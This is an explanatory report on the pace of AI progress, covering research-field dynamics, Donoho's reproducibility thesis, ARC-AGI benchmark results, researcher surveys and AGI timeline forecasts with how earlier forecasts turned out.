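| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

The most-cited papers also become harder to displace. The correlation between one year's ranking of the top 50 papers and the next year's rises from 0.25 in a subject with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in one with 100,000.

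Chu and Evans conclude that progress in large fields may have slowed, but their percentages also allow a milder reading. The most disruptive papers number about 88 in the smallest subject in the table, 360 in the middle one and 600 in the largest. The largest subject has a hundred times as many papers as the smallest but only about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. In the Jones model, this is a case of severely diminishing returns to effort, with λ at about 0.4 if we treat papers as a measure of effort. It doesn't show that adding papers reduces the total number of new ideas, unless the volume of papers also prevents people from noticing the good ones. Citations measure only attention, and large subjects may differ from small ones in other ways. Chu and Evans found that a subject's size still mattered after they allowed for the passage of time, but they could not rule out other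 causes.

AI may also be a partial exception. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post responding to the study, finds the study's conclusion plausible but argues that tools spread quickly even in a crowded field if a small laboratory can check that they work, as with deep learning and the gene-editing method CRISPR. New theories are harder to check, so they depend more on the opinion of established researchers. A crowded field could therefore still adopt a better tool quickly if that is what AGI needs, but crowding could be a serious obstacle if AGI needs a theoretical idea that performs badly at first.

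In *Could AI slow science?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) call the gap between output and results the production-progress paradox. They note that the number of scientific papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while by any available measure progress stayed constant or slowed. They compare speeding up the production of papers to adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay. AI tools could make the queue longer, because they help people write papers faster but not check them faster. In an earlier review, they found that errors in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers.

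Their claim about progress is less certain than the count of papers, because "any available measure" includes citation measures, which have the weaknesses just described. As with drug approvals and chips, progress may also have stayed constant despite growing effort because the problems are getting harder.

### Donoho's account of where the speed comes from

The Stanford statistician David Donoho agrees that AI research has sped up but gives less credit to money and computing. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he attributes the speed to three habits that matured together in the 2010s. Researchers share their data, share code that others can run immediately, and compete on public challenges scored by an agreed metric.

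Donoho thinks AI improved much faster than it otherwise would have because thousands of people could build directly on each other's work, which he calls "frictionless reproducibility". For example, a student in Brazil could read about a program that recognises 90% of the images in a public test, download the code and data, and reproduce the result that afternoon. If she then changed one step and got 91%, she could post her version, and somebody in Korea could start from there the next morning.

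He argues that all three habits are necessary. The Netflix Challenge, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, had shared data and a score, but contestants didn't have to share their code, so outsiders could see who was winning but couldn't build on the winning method. When people share data and code without a challenge, they have no common goal. Clinical researchers often can't share patients' data, so other teams can't repeat their work.

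Donoho also doubts that deep learning was essential. He thinks that if another method had won the 2012 image contest, researchers would have rushed to improve that instead, with similar results. This supports Hooker's view that the idea that wins the lottery needn't be the best one. But Donoho acknowledges that companies spent billions of dollars on staff and computing for deep learning, and his alternative history assumes the same investment in another method. He also credits Meta with important free software, and the US military with funding many of the early challenges. So better organisation and commercial money often worked together.

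Donoho's evidence is mainly examples, and the direction of cause is unclear. Fields where a program can score solutions may both improve quickly and find it easy to organise challenges. A better test would compare otherwise similar fields that adopted the habits at different times, but Donoho doesn't do this.

### What happens when companies keep methods secret

If Donoho's argument is right, secrecy should slow the field down. Suppose five companies each make four different discoveries a year. If they publish everything, each can build on all 20 instead of only its own four. Secrecy also means that when two companies look for the same thing, both have to do the same work.

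In 2023, Donoho complained that leading companies other than Meta often didn't share their data or models, which let them avoid proper comparison and criticism. He thought their lead was probably temporary, because open researchers would catch up and training costs couldn't grow by another factor of a hundred or a thousand. He was partly right, since DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months. But at the rate Epoch AI measured, training costs grow about 43-fold in three years, and larger budgets kept producing better results for longer than he expected.

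Timing is a more serious problem for Donoho's account. Leading companies had largely stopped publishing their methods by 2023, yet measured capabilities improved faster from 2024, so openness can't be the only source of speed. Progress might have been faster with more sharing, though, and companies still benefit from papers published earlier and from staff who change jobs and take ideas with them. Researchers inside a large company can also share data, code and scores with hundreds of colleagues, so the mechanism Donoho describes may now operate within companies rather than across the field.

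AI companies believe their secrets matter, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. If publishing them would help rivals go faster, secrecy slows the field as a whole while protecting the leader. But commercial research isn't always secret. Klinger and colleagues found that company papers up to 2020 were more likely than others to be about code and the code-sharing site GitHub, which suggests companies were then releasing more of their code than universities were. Sharing became less attractive to companies once their methods were worth billions.

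### The reply from scaling: the ARC tests

People who favour scaling can point out that the funded approach has passed tests its critics expected it to fail. The clearest case is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles Chollet created in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few examples of one grid of coloured squares turning into another, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most are easy for people. Memorising earlier puzzles doesn't help much because each has its own rule.

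*On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* reports that in 2024 Chollet doubted that approaches driven by scaling language models would solve ARC, though he considered this a question for experiment. He also said that existing methods had reached a plateau. Mike Knoop, who launched a prize for ARC with him, added that the longer the test went unsolved, the more plausible the plateau would seem.

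It did not last long. The scores below come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. In the third version, ARC-AGI-3, a model has to play unfamiliar games without instructions and work out the goal on its own.

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 (early version) | 76%, or 88% with far more compute |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
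| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 63% |

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The foundation treats its 63% score as the fair comparison with other models. Either score is a large improvement in six months, although the foundation has said it isn't claiming GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

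By Knoop's standard, language models had not reached a plateau in 2024. The results are also strong evidence against the claim that these models can only repeat what they have memorised. Training on public puzzles may have helped, as Knoop warned in 2024, but the foundation keeps some puzzles private for its official scores. Developers also try to do well on famous tests, so ARC may overstate how well a model handles new problems in general.

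Scaling alone may not deserve the credit. Chollet argued after the result of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that it was a new kind of system rather than a larger version of GPT-4o. It relied on reinforcement learning, which researchers had developed separately for decades. Companies had moved beyond the method Chollet had criticised, so their research wasn't as narrow as he feared. But they also benefited from an older line of research that people had continued to pursue, and such benefits are the main reason for wanting variety in research.

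Scores on coloured grids and simple games leave LeCun's objection largely unanswered, because these tests cover little of what a person knows about moving through a real kitchen. Test scores also can't settle Chollet's claim that the rush into language models set the field back five to ten years, since a different approach might have reached the same scores sooner. They can't settle Hooker's argument either, because a method that succeeds on hardware built for it will keep passing tests whether or not a neglected alternative would have done better.

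This makes the narrowing argument hard to refute, and its supporters still need evidence for it. The most persuasive evidence would be an alternative that matched leading models on new problems with much less compute, or that clearly beat them at physical tasks once it had comparable funding. LeCun's company is one attempt to build such an alternative.

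## What researchers and forecasters say about the pace

Chollet and LeCun are prominent, so their doubts may not be typical of the thousands of people who work on AI. AI Impacts has surveyed researchers since 2016, and several groups publish forecasts of when AI will reach particular milestones. These opinions show how people who know the evidence about money and computing interpret it, though they can't replace that evidence. We can also check some of their earlier forecasts against what happened.

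### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals to take its survey. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four editions of the survey. The last column of the table shows when respondents expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

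| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

AI Impacts published the latest edition of its survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, three months after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published in 2023 at any of five conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied.

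Over eight years, the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18, so researchers as a group came to expect an earlier date than their predecessors had. Different people answered each time, so we can't tell how many individuals changed their minds.

The dates also depend heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the date given a 50% chance was 2042. For every occupation, it was 2098. Machines that can do every task can presumably also do every job, so the two answers are hard to reconcile. The same questions gave inconsistent dates in 2023 too, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

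AI Impacts' first survey asked researchers whether AI had progressed faster in the second half of their careers than in the first. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 65% said it had, 24% saw no difference, and 11% thought progress had been slower. Most respondents therefore thought progress was speeding up before today's language models existed. But the question didn't specify a scale, so someone could truthfully answer "faster" about steady exponential progress.

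Half of the same researchers thought the argument for a self-reinforcing "intelligence explosion" was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right.

Cybernews ran a more recent but much smaller poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results. About 52% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods were enough, and 26% thought they might be. So roughly half agreed with McCarthy's old view that more computing won't suffice. Yet 66% thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18% of respondents held both views. These views are compatible, since a researcher who thinks a breakthrough is necessary can still expect it soon.

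### How a pace becomes a date

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster needs a measure, its current level, the level that corresponds to the milestone, and an assumption about how the measure will move from one level to the other. *Timelines Forecast* (2025), part of the research behind the *AI 2027* scenario, used METR's time horizon as its measure. Its milestone was a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that a company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply.

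Suppose the time horizon was 16 hours in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and the milestone is 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work. The time horizon would have to grow 125-fold, which takes just under seven doublings. That is about 28 months if each doubling takes four months, and about 49 months if each takes seven.

The table also shows two other paths. On the steepening path, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the slowing path, the doubling time doubles in January 2028. Whitfill and colleagues' model implies a slowdown of this size if the growth rate of compute halves.

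| Path | Four-month doubling at the start | Seven-month doubling at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Straight trend | August 2028 | May 2030 |
| Steepening trend | January 2028 | April 2029 |
| Slowing from January 2028 | March 2029 | September 2032 |

The slowdown delays the slow path by 28 months but the fast path by only seven, because the slow path still has most of its doublings left in January 2028. So someone who expects rapid progress can agree that compute growth will slow without changing their forecast much.

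A steepening trend soon gives absurd results. If a four-month doubling time shrinks by 10% with each doubling, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, and the time horizon becomes infinite in August 2029. A forecaster can use such a curve for a while, but has to explain what eventually stops the trend.

The starting level is also uncertain. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that models can manage software tasks about 20 times as long as METR's figures suggest when the results are easy and cheap to check, but only a half or a third as long when the tasks are picked at random from work inside AI companies. If task length doubles every four months, starting 20 times higher would bring the projected date forward by 17 months, and starting at half would delay it by four.

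Some forecasters combine several possible paths into one set of probabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The early dates come from extending METR's trend, perhaps with AI speeding up its own development. The later dates allow for a shortage of computing power around 2028, or for a weakness in current AI that its other limitations have hidden.

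### Three forecasts and three definitions

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* and updates its forecasts every few months. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people who were unusually accurate on earlier forecasting questions). Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part. The table gives their definitions and latest forecasts, which date from November 2026 for the AI Futures Project, April–May 2026 for the panel and July 2026 for Metaculus.

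| Group | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather use it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI on sale that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
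| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI, which has to pass a fixed set of language, mathematics and video-game tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "General" AI, which must also pass a two-hour Turing test and assemble a model car | October 2032 |

The AI Futures Project's forecast changed a lot between August and November. In August, the project forecast an earlier milestone, the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It used three measures: METR's time horizon, company revenue, and how much AI speeds up coding.

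For the coding method, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated that AI made coding twice as fast and that full automation would correspond to 20 times as fast. Since a factor of 1 means no help, he tracked the factor minus 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, and he assumed five months for each, which gives May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about two months, which would give spring 2027. Kokotajlo allowed for an unusually good recent model and for colleagues' more cautious estimates.

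All three measures gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But they had chosen many of the inputs by judgement, and acknowledged that they might unconsciously have chosen values that confirmed what they already believed.

Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's help alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it had been historically. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of that happening by November below 4%. His median for a superhuman AI researcher had been around the end of 2028, but the whole team now thought one was likely in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed AI down.

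Most of the methods compared gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for a superhuman AI researcher. One method extends the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments, in a straight line. It gives a date by the end of 2027 even with no further acceleration, because the current rate of improvement is already much faster than the old one.

The earliest date, February 2027, comes from Lifland and colleagues, who ran their model many times and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. That estimate fell in the least likely 4% of the model's predictions, so the model itself may be wrong, and they say they reached no strong conclusion about why it failed. Their method is reasonable if the model is sound. The agreement between the other methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them rely on data from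 Anthropic.

The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He thinks many forecasters who shortened their timelines after METR's report should have done so months earlier, when the companies were already describing the same acceleration.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The 2050 date assumes that they will. Allowing for the 20% chance that they won't, AGI becomes more likely than not by roughly 2057.

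Part of the gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project comes from definitions. A system that one company uses internally and at great expense could meet the AI Futures Project's definition years before it met the institute's conditions on cost and availability. But the panel's members also seem to expect slower progress, judging by their answers about METR's benchmark. The median expert thought the longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time would grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by December, a doubling about every seven months. The median date for eight-hour tasks, however, was 2030. Even if AI reached eight hours at the start of that year, each doubling after 2026 would take more than two years. Either the experts expect a sharp slowdown or they answered the two questions without comparing them.

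### Why a date can move later while AI improves

A forecast date moves later whenever progress is slower than the forecaster expected, even if progress is fast. Suppose someone starts from the 16-hour time horizon, assumes it will double every four months and predicts that it will reach 2,000 hours in August 2028. After the first year, the time horizon should be 128 hours. If it has doubled every seven months instead, it will be about 52 hours. AI will be able to do tasks more than three times as long as it could a year earlier, but the forecaster will have to move the date to May 2030 if the seven-month pace continues.

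The same result can lead two people to revise their forecasts in opposite directions. After a year of four-month doublings, someone who gave AGI a 50% chance by 2027 might lower that estimate because they expected even faster progress, while someone who gave it 5% should probably raise theirs.

Forecasters also revise their methods. Eli Lifland's median forecast for AI that surpasses top experts moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 by November 2025. During those months, he corrected errors in the project's forecasting model, and METR's trial found that AI was slowing experienced programmers down. AI models kept improving, but he became less confident about how quickly those improvements would lead to useful research.

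In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's revised tasks showed faster growth.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for its authors to grade it. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, with more data, the project had raised its estimate to 70–90%.

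The scenario, published in April 2025, had AI go from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become 32, and the year itself becomes about 18 months, so the transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay it further, not counting any speedup from AI itself.

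Lifland and Kokotajlo's grade was 58–66% when they averaged over categories of predictions, but over individual predictions the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They preferred the lower figures, which were less flattering to their scenario. In their first grading, they also estimated AI's contribution to software research at only 17% of what they had predicted for that point. Nine months later, they calculated from METR's report that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. This large swing partly reflects real progress, but it also suggests that nobody could measure AI's contribution well in February.

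Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly benchmark results would improve. On 8 May 2026, before the institute's survey had closed, METR reported an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. That was above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the experts' median of 3.4 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher writes that she made forecasts for 2026 on 14 January and found them much too conservative a month later.

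Forecasters have sometimes overestimated how much AI would help people. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomised trial in which people attempted three core laboratory tasks with or without language models from mid-2025. The median forecaster expected 27% of those with AI to succeed, but 5% did. For the group without AI, forecasters expected 12%, and the result was 7%. They therefore overestimated how well participants would do in general, and also expected AI to more than double the success rate when it brought no improvement. In METR's early programming trial, experts predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 38–39%, but it added 19%, according to 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education site that reproduces METR's summary.

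These cases fit Naam's argument that benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work difficult, though in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* he calls some of the forecasters' past predictions "stunningly accurate". METR's assessment of Anthropic is an important exception, because AI seems to have helped there more than even aggressive forecasters expected. Both trials also used models now well over a year old.

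### How much weight the opinions deserve

Frontier companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts recruits survey respondents, so its survey probably includes too few researchers with inside knowledge of unreleased models. If these researchers expect faster progress than academics do, the survey's forecast dates are somewhat too late.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at frontier companies. Inside knowledge could explain the difference. But people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to join a company that is trying to build it, and they then work alongside colleagues who agree. An interview study of 25 people can't separate these explanations.

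Staff and executives also gain financially when investors believe that AGI is close. One safeguard is to ask for predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for naming a date, but argues that the prediction was unlikely to come true and should have included intermediate steps that outsiders could check. METR's assessment is better evidence than such a prediction because people without a stake in the company examined the company's records.

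The 10% response rate could also bias the results, since researchers with strong views about AGI may be more willing to answer a survey about it. Grace and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, checked the 2023 edition for this bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about traits that AI Impacts could look up for everyone it invited, but it can't rule out a difference in opinions, because nobody knows what the researchers who didn't respond would have said.

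Careless wording can mislead a survey's readers as well as its respondents. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030, but it had asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario best matched reality. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to disagree about what happened, would give the same answer as one who sees a real chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected the report after a critic pointed this out. Some questions are less sensitive to wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four differently worded questions about extremely bad outcomes from AI got similar answers.

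Expertise in AI doesn't guarantee skill at predicting AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that nobody has a track record on this question, because it has never been resolved. It also reports wide disagreement among experts on a narrower question, which a median forecast would hide. In 2025, a quarter of the institute's experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it at most 30%.

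Forecasters can make such disagreements more useful by agreeing on what evidence would change their minds. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely a rapid acceleration would be if AI systems achieved various hypothetical test results. If one forecaster would give a 60% chance of acceleration after a particular result and another only 10%, they disagree about what the test means, and better models alone won't settle that. If both would give 60% but disagree about whether AI will pass, running the test will bring their forecasts closer.
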